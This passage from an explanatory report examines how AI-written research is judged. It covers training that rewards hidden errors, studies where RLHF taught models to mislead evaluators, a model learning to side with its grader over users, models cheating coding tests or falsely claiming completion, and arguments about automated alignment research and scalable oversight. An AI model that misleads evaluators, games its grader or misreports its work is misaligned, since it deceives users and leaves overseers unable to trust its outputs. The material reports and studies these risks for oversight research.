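If developers train the model to imitate the accepted drafts, its next 100 drafts will include about 86 sound ones and 14 with hidden errors. All of them will pass, so the verdicts will provide no further signal for improving the model. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports something similar with a model judge that scored answers against a list of criteria. At one stage of training, all eight answers got full marks on 41.2% of prompts. In a separate check, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42 when the researchers told the judge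 not to reward answers merely for claiming to be correct.

Further training can make hidden errors rarer or more common, depending on whether the judges prefer sound drafts or drafts with hidden errors. The table applies the e^(r/β) rule to the 60 sound drafts and the 10 with hidden errors.

| How often judges prefer a draft with a hidden error to a sound one | Flawed share after light training (β = 1) | Flawed share after heavy training (β = 0.2) |
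|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 2% |
| 50% | 14% | 14% |
| 60% | 20% | 56% |

In the first row, the judges don't identify the error, but they find the draft slightly worse, and training amplifies this weak preference. This may be why imperfect judges are often good enough. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) mentions earlier work in which weaker supervisors still improved a model a lot because their signals pointed in roughly the right direction. Errors are dangerous when they make a text more attractive, as leaving out an inconvenient study can.

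Training may also turn errors that judges catch into errors they miss. Suppose the model learns to fix 20 of the 30 drafts with obvious errors and to disguise the errors in the other 10, perhaps by replacing an invented reference with a real one that doesn't support the claim. Of the 100 drafts, 80 are now sound and 20 have hidden errors. Judges now accept all 100 drafts, up from 70, but 20% of the accepted drafts are flawed, up from 14%.

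### An experiment with misled evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). They used two small models that are now long out of date. One answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs.

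For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated human evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

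| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after training | Wrong outputs they approved, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share of correct outputs barely increased. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

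The evaluators tried at least as hard with the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds, compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and could pass all the evaluators' tests, whereas the untrained model's typically failed the first one. On the questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. When Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for actual correctness, the models gave more correct outputs and, when wrong, misled people far less often.

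In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems in the experiment's code. The reward models for the question task weren't given the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model that answered the questions was given only the beginning of each passage, which in about 87% of cases didn't contain enough information to find the answer. The code also truncated about a third of the programming problems.

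Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the three set-ups with the full passages, a newer model and instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though the original pattern of rising rewards and falling accuracy didn't return. They didn't repeat the human part of the study, and they don't dispute that training on human feedback can reward models for misleading people.

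Wen's team told them that it had limited the information deliberately, because real judges often can't read everything either. The original paper doesn't mention this. Developers would normally let a model read the passage it has to answer questions about, so the experiment is weak evidence about ordinary training. It is closer to what might happen if judges scored the night-shift review without opening its sources, though even then the model could read them.

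Later studies have found similar effects. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on human feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to over 80%. In a test about advising shoppers, the training also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and half-truths. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained model beat its untrained version when judges scored answers against a list of criteria, but lost when similar judges compared the answers as a whole. Scoring by the list rewarded completeness more than it penalised factual errors and irrelevance.

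*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports that a training method that rewarded supported claims led a model to add claims that were supported but irrelevant. A model trained this way could improve its score on the night-shift review by adding well-referenced sentences about the history of factory work.

### Models that side with their grader

Beyond a few tricks, a model may also learn the more general skill of working out what its grader rewards. This is hard to detect, because a model that follows the grader behaves just like one that follows the user whenever the grader rewards what the user wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a way to tell the two apart.

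They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents in which the automated grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. If each copy then wrote code in the style its documents said the grader preferred, the model was following the grader's preference over the users'. They ran the same test with OpenAI's leadership in place of users.

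On average across 14 coding tests, later versions of the model sided with the grader more than earlier ones. Choices that didn't involve the grader, such as between users and leadership, changed much less. In another test, the model could complete a task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% when they described it as rewarding honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, so the effect of the grader's supposed preference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over training.

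These results come from an older model, automated graders and mostly coding tasks. The trend was stronger in some tests than in others, and safety training might have reduced the effect. But newer models show signs of the same tendency. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

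If a model learned to follow human judges in this way, it would have a reason to avoid only the 30 errors they catch, not the 10 they miss. The judges couldn't tell it from a model trying to write a sound review, because they would give both equally good marks.

### The AI Security Institute's argument

In May 2026, Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute applied this reasoning to AI safety research in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps study the safety of the next, and people gradually hand over more of the work. The research leads to an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model isn't scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). They argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research aren't scheming.

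Their argument depends on a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, while a fuzzy task doesn't. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks well. For example, they can easily tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't say exactly how. Hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks are those that people judge with systematic errors. An example is deciding what a test of a model's honesty shows about its behaviour after release.

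Human researchers also make mistakes on such tasks, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to spot. One reason is that training on human approval leaves the errors that people miss, as in the example of the 100 drafts. Human authors also learn what reviewers accept, but Bowkis and colleagues think the pressure to win approval is stronger for research done by AI.

AI agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would make, so reviewers may not think to look for them. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Future agents may rely on arguments that people can't follow at all, and they will produce more research than people can review carefully. Agents built from the same model will also tend to make the same mistakes.

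Correct papers can also add up to a wrong assessment. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model is safe, but all rely on the same unproven theory of how models behave. Suppose, for illustration, that each paper has a 20% chance of being misleading, and the assessment is wrong only if all ten are. If the papers are independent, the chance of a wrong assessment is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten are misleading exactly when the shared theory is false, the chance is 20%. Each paper may describe its own result and uncertainty correctly, so a reviewer who checks them one by one would find nothing wrong.

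In the night-shift review, ten studies could likewise look like ten confirmations of a result even though they all used the same unsuitable memory test.

Most of this is argument rather than evidence, though the paper does cite figures on current models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples to have finished. These figures show that models make serious errors under pressure, but Bowkis and colleagues say that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. They cite no study comparing how often reviewers miss errors in AI research and in human research of similar quality. The selection effect is a good reason to expect a difference, but nobody knows how large it is.

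### Better judges

Developers could reduce the problem by using better judges. If more knowledgeable judges also caught five of the 10 hidden errors, they would accept 65 drafts, and only 8% of those would be flawed. Wen and colleagues' test with a correct reward suggests that better judgements would lead to better models, but they didn't compare judges of different ability. Training judges may help only a little, as it did in the BMJ's trial.

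Developers could also ask a model to point out its most important decisions, have judges discuss their verdicts in a structured way, or help judges with AI critics and debates. Bowkis and colleagues support improving human judgement but doubt that this will be enough for the hardest tasks.

Skilled judges are also scarce. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner paid experienced AI safety researchers $150 an hour, while each of their AI agents cost about $4 an hour. If a sleep specialist charged $150 an hour and needed 30 hours to check each draft, comparing two drafts would cost $9,000. At this rate, LitReview Arena's roughly 3,000 judgements would cost $27 million and take 180,000 hours, or about 100 years of full-time work.

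With a reward model, developers can use fewer expert comparisons, because the model learns to score drafts that the experts never see. But developers need judges for many subjects, and they can't quickly increase the number of people who have spent years studying sleep and memory by paying more. If developers save money by giving experts only ten minutes for each comparison, the experts will miss many errors they could have caught with more time.

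### Learning from tasks with checkable answers

Skills that a model learns on checkable tasks may carry over to other tasks. Yin and colleagues tested this with a small model, Qwen3-4B. They trained some copies on maths problems graded by an automatic check and others on open-ended chat requests graded by a reward model, using 5,000 prompts each time.

| Training | Maths problems (MATH500) | Open-ended requests (Arena-Hard) | Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2) |
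|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 26.5 | 4.3 |
| Maths with an automatic check | 79.8 | 64.2 | 29.9 |
| Chat with a reward model | 79.2 | 79.4 | 61.2 |

Maths training helped a lot with open-ended requests, producing 71% of the gain from chat training on one test and 45% on the other. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions scored about as well on both tests, so adding more didn't seem to close the gap. However, another AI model judged the open-ended answers, so the higher scores show that the answers became more appealing to that judge, which could have missed errors in them.

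Skill also seems to carry over less well to much harder tasks. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, sorted the questions in six test sets into ten levels of difficulty, based on the results of thousands of models. Training on one level helped most with neighbouring levels. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and sometimes the model did worse than before training. Earlier studies found better transfer. Hase and colleagues (2024), for example, found that training on easy questions often prepared models for hard ones about as well as training on hard questions did.

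All these test sets have known answers, so researchers could measure how well the training carried over. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers can't measure this directly on hard-to-supervise tasks. A model's good writing isn't strong evidence that maths training improves judgement, because people can judge writing fairly well and developers have trained models on people's feedback.

Chen and colleagues avoided this difficulty by choosing problems that benchmarks can measure. Their AI agents looked for training methods that reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour, including making claims that a given source doesn't support. For all ten, the highest-scoring method also worked on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark instead of several, the improvement didn't carry over. These results are encouraging for reducing unsupported claims,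 but the study has no comparable measure of whether a text leaves out something important or weighs conflicting evidence well.

In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike, who now works on alignment at Anthropic, also proposes making more of this research measurable by writing detailed scoring criteria and having models repeat the most interesting results many times. Leike expects people to be able to read and understand the work of a human-level AI researcher, but concedes that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, despite spending much of the year on them, and that the team doesn't really know why.

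Jacob Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, replied in the online discussion *Scalable oversight at Resolution* that closely related models make related mistakes, and that there is no independent check to catch them. If so, a model that repeats a result ten times could make the same mistake each time.

### Mistakes that come to light later

People don't have to catch every mistake on first reading, because some come to light when others use the work. Wen and colleagues' paper passed peer review at ICLR, a major AI conference, despite the problems in its experiment. Chandna and colleagues found them only because they wanted to build on the code and noticed that the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

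Bowkis and colleagues agree that science often corrects itself in this way. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, but experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. But Bowkis and colleagues note that self-correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where ideas are harder to test. Correction may also come too late in AI safety, where the first clear sign of a wrong assessment could be a dangerous model already in use. Historical examples can't show what share of errors are eventually found, because nobody can count the errors that remain undiscovered.

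Later use of a literature review is more likely to expose some errors than others. If the night-shift review recommends an unsuitable memory test, an experiment using that test may give strange results, which the researcher may trace back to the review. But a researcher who unknowingly repeats the long-term study that the review omitted may get good results and never learn of the omission. By the time an error is discovered, developers may already have used a favourable verdict on the review to train the next model.

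## Can another AI model do the judging?

Developers who can't get enough expert verdicts often use a model judge, an AI model that scores or compares work. Zhao and colleagues tested one, Alibaba's open model Qwen3-235B, on 500 of the comparisons that experts had judged in LitReview Arena. They gave it the experts' five questions and a short prompt.

The experts ranked the human drafts first for overall usefulness. Qwen's verdicts put them eighth out of ten, with 310 points compared with 2,490 for GPT-5.2. Qwen scored 61% for matching the experts on individual comparisons, where guessing would have scored 50%. Zhao and colleagues think it mistook fluent, model-like writing for quality.

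Nearly all of the mismatch in the rankings comes from the human drafts. Without them, the order of the nine AI systems in the published ratings is almost the same as the experts' order, with a rank correlation of 0.97. With the human drafts included, the correlation is 0.64. Zhao and colleagues report 0.467, perhaps because they recalculated the experts' ranking from the 500 comparisons alone. So even this judge might help a developer choose between AI systems, though some of the nine were so weak that ranking them was easy. It couldn't show whether AI had caught up with human authors.

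### Why agreement between models proves little

Zhao and colleagues compared Qwen's verdicts with those of a second model, DeepSeek-V3.2. The two models agreed on overall usefulness 75% of the time, which a developer might take as confirmation of Qwen's verdicts.

Suppose each of two judges is right 60% of the time. If they make their mistakes independently, they agree in 52% of cases (0.6² + 0.4²), and their shared verdict is right in 69% of those. If they agree in 75% of cases, they must make many of the same mistakes. Both are then right in 47.5% of cases and both wrong in 27.5%, so their shared verdict is right 63% of the time, which is little better than the 60% from one judge alone.

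### LitJudge, a judge with expert examples

To bring model judges closer to the experts, Zhao and colleagues built LitJudge. It gives a model up to nine examples along with the two drafts:

- three earlier comparisons of drafts with a similar structure, with the experts' verdicts
- three earlier comparisons on similar topics, also with verdicts
- three research gaps from human-written drafts, as samples of good suggestions

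The table gives the rank correlation with the experts for two models, each with and without these examples.

| Question | Qwen alone | Qwen with LitJudge | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with LitJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.552 | 0.576 | 0.673 | 0.855 |
| Claim support | 0.442 | 0.673 | 0.370 | 0.867 |
| Structure | 0.467 | 0.649 | 0.721 | 0.830 |
| Research suggestions | 0.430 | 0.842 | 0.766 | 0.879 |
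| Overall usefulness | 0.467 | 0.792 | 0.770 | 0.952 |

On overall usefulness, the examples raised Qwen's correlation from 0.467 to 0.792. Random examples raised it to 0.634, so about half of the gain didn't depend on choosing them carefully. Using a better model helped about as much as the examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.809 alone and 0.976 with LitJudge, meaning only two pairs of neighbours in the ranking were swapped. The 0.467 therefore reflects one fairly weak judge. But GPT-5.4 alone did worse than Qwen on claim support, so a stronger model isn't necessarily a better judge of everything.

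Experts still have to supply new verdicts when LitJudge is used in another field or when topics change. Like a reward model, it also misses the problems that experts miss. Experts often disagreed about which draft supported its claims better, so an AI judge could predict their average verdict well even if it couldn't identify whether any source supports any claim.

The model may also learn a shortcut from the examples. Human drafts usually won, so it could improve a lot just by learning to recognise human writing. Zhao and colleagues recommend using LitJudge to screen drafts during development, together with separate checks of claims and citations.

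Model judges have also done poorly on shorter texts. *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) collected 7,323 comparisons of answers, mostly 250 to 300 words long, on subjects from law to engineering. It tested 17 automatic methods, from counting shared words to asking a model, and gave each one a reference answer approved by experts. The best method was right 61% of the time on average, compared with 80% for people with doctorates. The models hardly ever recognised a tie. When people had judged two answers equally good, the best model agreed in only 9% of the English cases and 15% of the Chinese ones. The models were from the generation of GPT-4o and o1-mini. Newer ones would probably do better, especially with a reference answer, but nobody has one for the night-shift review.

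### How many planted errors do AI systems find?

A list of errors is more useful than a ranking to a researcher with a single draft. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested how many 11 AI systems could find. The first set of errors was too easy to find, so Litvak made them subtler, often by deleting a sentence instead of changing one. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors for about 30 cents a paper. The worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93.

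These results look much better than the 30% that the BMJ's reviewers managed, but the papers and errors were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. For example, Litvak had removed from one paper the statements about whether the researchers had registered their plans in advance and whether they had reported everything they measured. A careful reviewer would ask about both, because researchers who measure many things and report only a few can make a chance result look real. All 11 systems missed the same seven in 100 errors. If they had missed errors independently, they would all have missed only about one in 6,500, so adding more systems of the same kind would probably not help much.

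A missing study should be even harder to notice, because psychologists broadly agree on what a paper should disclose, but there is no standard list of works that a literature review should cite.

Litvak didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and most of them had nothing to do with the planted errors. They may point to real flaws in the original papers, or they may be wrong. All the systems together made 3,641 comments, many of them duplicates. If an expert needed two minutes for each, sorting them would take about 12 hours per paper.

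### False alarms and misquoted sources

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured both. They planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent papers, half on astrophysics and half on machine learning, and ran AI reviewers on these and on clean copies. Their own system, Skepthical, caught the most errors in astrophysics, 71%. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions caught the most in machine learning, 81%. Instructions mattered a lot. Anthropic's agent Claude Code caught 29% of the astrophysics errors when they asked only for a referee report, and 61% when they told it in detail what to check and how.

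For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags on clean copies were clearly false. Flags about mathematics were false more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. But these rates are less certain than the catch rates, because a panel of AI models did most of the marking. The panel members' verdicts correlated at about 0.9 when they checked which errors on a list of planted ones a system had found, but at only 0.32 to 0.58 when they judged whether a new general criticism was justified.

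The planted citation errors are the closest match to claims in a literature review that the cited sources don't support. Some changed a number from the cited paper, and others reversed its conclusion. In astrophysics, Skepthical caught 47% of them and no other system caught more than 27%. Skepthical has to open the cited papers. Claude Code could have opened them too, but never did. In machine learning, however, several systems that didn't have to open any sources caught 58% to 60%, slightly more than Skepthical. Zubeldia and colleagues think models can recognise many false statements in that field from memory.

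A model probably knows less about night-shift work and memory than about machine learning, so a researcher should make it open the sources. Even then, if the night-shift review has 24 serious misquotations, the number expected at the human rate, a checker that catches 47% would find about 11 and miss 13. Skepthical's most common failure was not selecting the faulty claim for checking, which developers could fix by having a system check all 300 claims.

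In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a checker based on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 published AI papers. The checker flagged an average of 4.7 per paper. The researchers examined 316 of these flags by hand and confirmed 263 (83%). In a separate test, the checker caught 60% of 90 planted errors.

One confirmed mistake was a description of a dataset as containing 30 million pairs when it had about 300,000. The checker had no search tool, so the true size must have come from its training. If real mistakes are as hard to find as the planted ones, and 83% of all the checker's flags are right, the papers contain about 6.5 mistakes each (4.7 × 0.83 / 0.60). This estimate is rough because the 316 flags all came from papers in which the checker had reported at least one potentially serious mistake.

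### Forty-five scientists assess the assessors

Planted errors have known answers, but a good reviewer also notices problems that nobody planted. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists assess criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own peer reviewers and from three AI models, which could also read the papers' supplementary files and code. The scientists spent 469 hours on 2,960 criticisms in their own fields, deciding whether each was correct, then whether it was significant, then whether it came with enough evidence.

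| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2 beat the best human reviewers on the combined measure, while the other two models' scores were too close to the human reviewers' to tell apart. But each model could make at most five criticisms per paper, while people averaged about nine, and a reviewer limited to five will tend to leave out trivial ones. The best human reviewers' criticisms earned about twice as many top ratings in total as GPT-5.2's (544 compared with 259). The AI criticisms also came in a distinctive format, with quotations and comments, so the scientists could probably tell which criticisms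 were AI-generated.

The models were good at laborious checks, such as reading the authors' code. Their most common weakness was a lack of knowledge of a field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing everything needed to reproduce its analysis, although physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, normally keep such material internal. The models also reported that things were missing when they were in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised an air pollution study for not correcting a known bias, although the study devoted an equation and several lines to the correction.

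Pairs of scientists who rated the same criticisms agreed 86% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, 60% on how significant it was and 88% on whether it had enough evidence. Kim and colleagues then had models rate the same criticisms. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the scientists on correctness 88% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with each other.

Claude's agreement with the scientists doesn't show that a model can pick out bad criticisms, because the scientists had accepted most of the criticisms. Their kappa for correctness was only 0.28, which implies that each of them accepted about 89%. A judge that called every criticism correct would therefore have matched them about 89% of the time, more often than Claude did.

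### How many judges is a panel worth?

Kim and colleagues also found that the AI reviewers repeated each other. When they paired criticisms from two reviewers of the same paper, both criticisms made the same point in 21% of pairs if the reviewers were AI models, but in only 3% if they were people. Together, the three models commented on 83% of the parts of a paper that a human reviewer had criticised, but made only 46% of the human reviewers' criticisms.

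Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far model judges share errors. Among ten judges, the average correlation between any two judges' errors was 0.21. This seems low, but it has a large effect. By a standard formula, n judges whose errors correlate at ρ are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For ten judges that is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, which is also the figure Hossain and colleagues give. With the same correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than five. The best models shared errors more than the others did, even when they came from different companies.

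A panel of AI judges can provide far fewer independent votes than it has members. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families on short questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and found that together they were worth about two independent votes. Using a different kind of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of judge, called a decision model.

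These results seem to conflict with Litvak's because the models were combined differently. A majority vote drops a problem that only one model notices, just as it does with human reviewers. Litvak's pooled list kept such problems, which raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93. In Zubeldia and colleagues' test on astrophysics, Skepthical and Claude Code found citation errors almost independently, so together they would have caught about 61%, compared with 47% and 27% separately.

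### Checking the claims on which every attempt agrees

A developer who already uses the strongest model has no better model to act as judge. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) had a model check its own work on long professional tasks, such as writing reports and building spreadsheets. The model first attempted each task ten times. On tasks from banking, law and consulting, when all ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 agreed on a value, that value was wrong 34% of the time. Where the attempts disagreed, at least one had the right answer in 74% of cases, but the most common answer was right in only 47%.

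VeriHarness therefore splits the checking into two jobs. One copy of the model looks for evidence to settle the claims on which the attempts differ. Another tries to disprove the claims on which they agree. In one example, two attempts gave a company's revenue as 100 million dollars and a third gave 120 million. The first copy found that the two had used a draft of the accounts and that the correct figure was 120 million. The second found that the accounts were in euros, so all three attempts had the wrong currency. A third copy then weighs the findings and decides what to correct.

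With Claude Opus 4.8, this raised the average score on five sets of tasks from 49.6 to 56.1, while a majority vote among the ten attempts reached only 50.4. Most of the benefit came from tasks where the attempts disagreed. On one set, using the checks to choose the best attempt gained 6.1 points on those tasks and 0.6 where all the attempts gave the same answer. When the second copy missed an error that the attempts shared, about 70% of the time it had checked an earlier, correct step and hadn't reached the wrong one.

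VeriHarness looks for omissions by comparing the work with the instructions. This works if a client has asked for six sections and the report has five. But a request for "a review of how night-shift work affects memory" doesn't name the studies to include, so the comparison wouldn't reveal that one is missing.

### Which checks still need an expert?

A researcher can hand over only one check almost completely, which is whether the cited works exist, since a program with access to a good index can look up all 120.

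A model that opens the sources is already useful for a first check of whether they support a review's claims. If it finds 11 of the 24 serious misquotations in the night-shift review and raises two false alarms, the specialist can check all 13 flags in 78 minutes, compared with 30 hours for a full check. But the model would miss the other 13 misquotations, which is probably too many for a researcher planning an expensive experiment.

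Models can help with coverage by suggesting works to add, which are easy to look up. If a model finds nothing to add, that is weak evidence that nothing is missing. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a test of literature searching in which models found less than a tenth of the hardest targets. They also describe a tool for checking whether mathematical results are new, which found nothing when the earlier work was outside the collections it searched. None of the planted-error tests removed an important study from a literature review.

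An AI model can partly judge synthesis. The more capable systems in Zubeldia and colleagues' test caught a little under half of the clear but not blatant general errors, such as a method that contradicts the results or a mention of evidence that isn't in the paper. A model might therefore notice when the night-shift review contradicts itself. But deciding which side the studies favour takes knowledge of the field, and the most common complaint about the AI reviewers of the *Nature* papers was that they didn't know the field's norms.

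LitJudge can predict experts' average preference between AI systems on usefulness. But the researcher who ordered the night-shift review still has to decide whether this draft helps with the particular experiment they have in mind.

These limits may already be out of date. The planted-error tests used models released before GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), and no published test of this kind seems to include the newest models. Gusev and Bernal Neira recommend repeating such tests with each new model, because a failure is evidence only about the model that failed.

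## Can AI help people judge work beyond their own knowledge?

A researcher who lacks the knowledge to check the night-shift review could let a model judge it, but would then have to trust the model's verdict. The researcher could instead judge the review and use the model only for help, such as a list of suspected errors. AI safety researchers call methods like this scalable oversight. They hope these methods will let people supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors, because the help should be easier to check than the work itself.

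To find out whether such a method works, somebody has to know the right answers. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a test, now known as sandwiching, that has three steps:

1. Researchers choose a task at which an AI system is better than most people but worse than experts.
2. Non-experts use the AI to do or judge the task, without any help from experts.
3. Experts score the results.

For example, a psychology graduate could judge the night-shift review with AI help, and a sleep specialist could then score the graduate's verdict. If a method of AI help passed many such tests, people might trust it on work that no expert can judge.

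### An early demonstration

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version in which people chatted with an Anthropic model while answering multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from exams in specialised subjects, and others were about stories of around 5,000 words, which people had only five minutes to search. The researchers used published estimates of expert performance instead of testing experts themselves.

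| Who answered | Exam questions | Questions about stories |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| The AI alone, at its best | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the AI | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the AI, by weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the AI did better than people alone or the AI alone. But only four people's answers counted on each task, after the researchers excluded a fifth person who had beaten the AI unaided. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which isn't possible when nobody knows it.

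*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) later reanalysed the conversations. On the exam questions, people were right more often when they had talked to the AI less, and most often when they hadn't talked to it at all. This suggests a simple strategy of answering the questions one knows and accepting the AI's answers to the rest.

The published scores fit this explanation. If people either know an answer or guess among four options, an unaided score of 57.2% means they know 43% of the answers. The AI also scored 57.2% when it answered without reasoning first. If people accepted its answers to everything they didn't know, and it did equally well on those questions, they would score 75.6%, almost exactly their actual score. The same calculation for the stories gives 72%, less than people scored, so they seem to have contributed more there, where they could ask the AI for a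 quotation and look for it in the text.

People who accept the AI's answer whenever they don't know better can't discover its mistakes that way, so they aren't overseeing it. This approach would also fail on synthesis in the night-shift review, which a newcomer can't judge unaided. Participants in the original experiment found the AI less helpful with questions of interpretation than with questions of fact.

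### Research that makes people more confident in wrong answers

In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question and knew it was usually, but not always, right. They spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also had a list of things to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

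People with the list got 73% of the questions right, and people without it got 74%. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done just as well by accepting all of its answers instead of each spending about 16 hours on research.

The research even made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. Several participants took a lack of contradicting evidence as confirmation, including one who had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer". The list didn't help much, because experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

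GPT-4 is long out of date, and a newer model might suggest better research. But the same bias could affect someone who searches for studies missing from the night-shift review. If they don't find the largest long-term study, they will probably trust the review more than before.

### Decomposition

People can also divide a task into parts small enough to judge. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI did this with whole books in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). A version of GPT-3 summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until a single summary covered the book. At each level, people wrote summaries for the model to imitate or chose the better of two. They didn't have to read the book, which would have made each judgement over 50 times as expensive.

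The model's summaries matched human summaries for about 5% of books. They usually included important events but often left out important details or missed the broader context.

Wu and colleagues mention summarising a whole field of research as a task that is hard to judge. A checker applying their method to the night-shift review would first compare a summary of each of the 120 cited works with the work itself, then compare each section with the summaries it uses, and finally compare the conclusion with the sections.

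The whole could be misleading even if each part passes. Suppose each summary correctly reports whether a study found memory loss but doesn't name the memory test, which seems a minor detail in any one study. Someone checking the section then can't see that the studies that found harm used a different test from the others. Such losses can also add up, so if each of three levels keeps 90% of the information that matters, the conclusion reflects only 73% of it (0.9³). The process also leaves out the missing long-term study, because the summaries cover only the works that the review cites.

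The missing context in the book summaries fits this argument, but GPT-3 was a weak model and might have lost the context anyway. Wu and colleagues leave open how many real tasks people can divide this way.

A newer version of decomposition has the AI answer the parts it is confident about and leave the others to a person. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Google's Gemini on 3,957 items, including factual questions, reasoning problems and records of what AI agents had done. The majority answer of three people was right 64.5% of the time with this help and 62.5% without it. But on items that Gemini got wrong when working alone, their accuracy was 21.8% with help and 36.2% without. On one set of questions, Gemini had filled in 96% of the parts, so people were mostly reading its answers.

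### Critique

A model can instead point out possible flaws for a person to confirm. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to criticise summaries (a paragraph at most) of stories and articles. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. When someone had written a summary to mislead, people with critiques found the intended flaw 50% more often.

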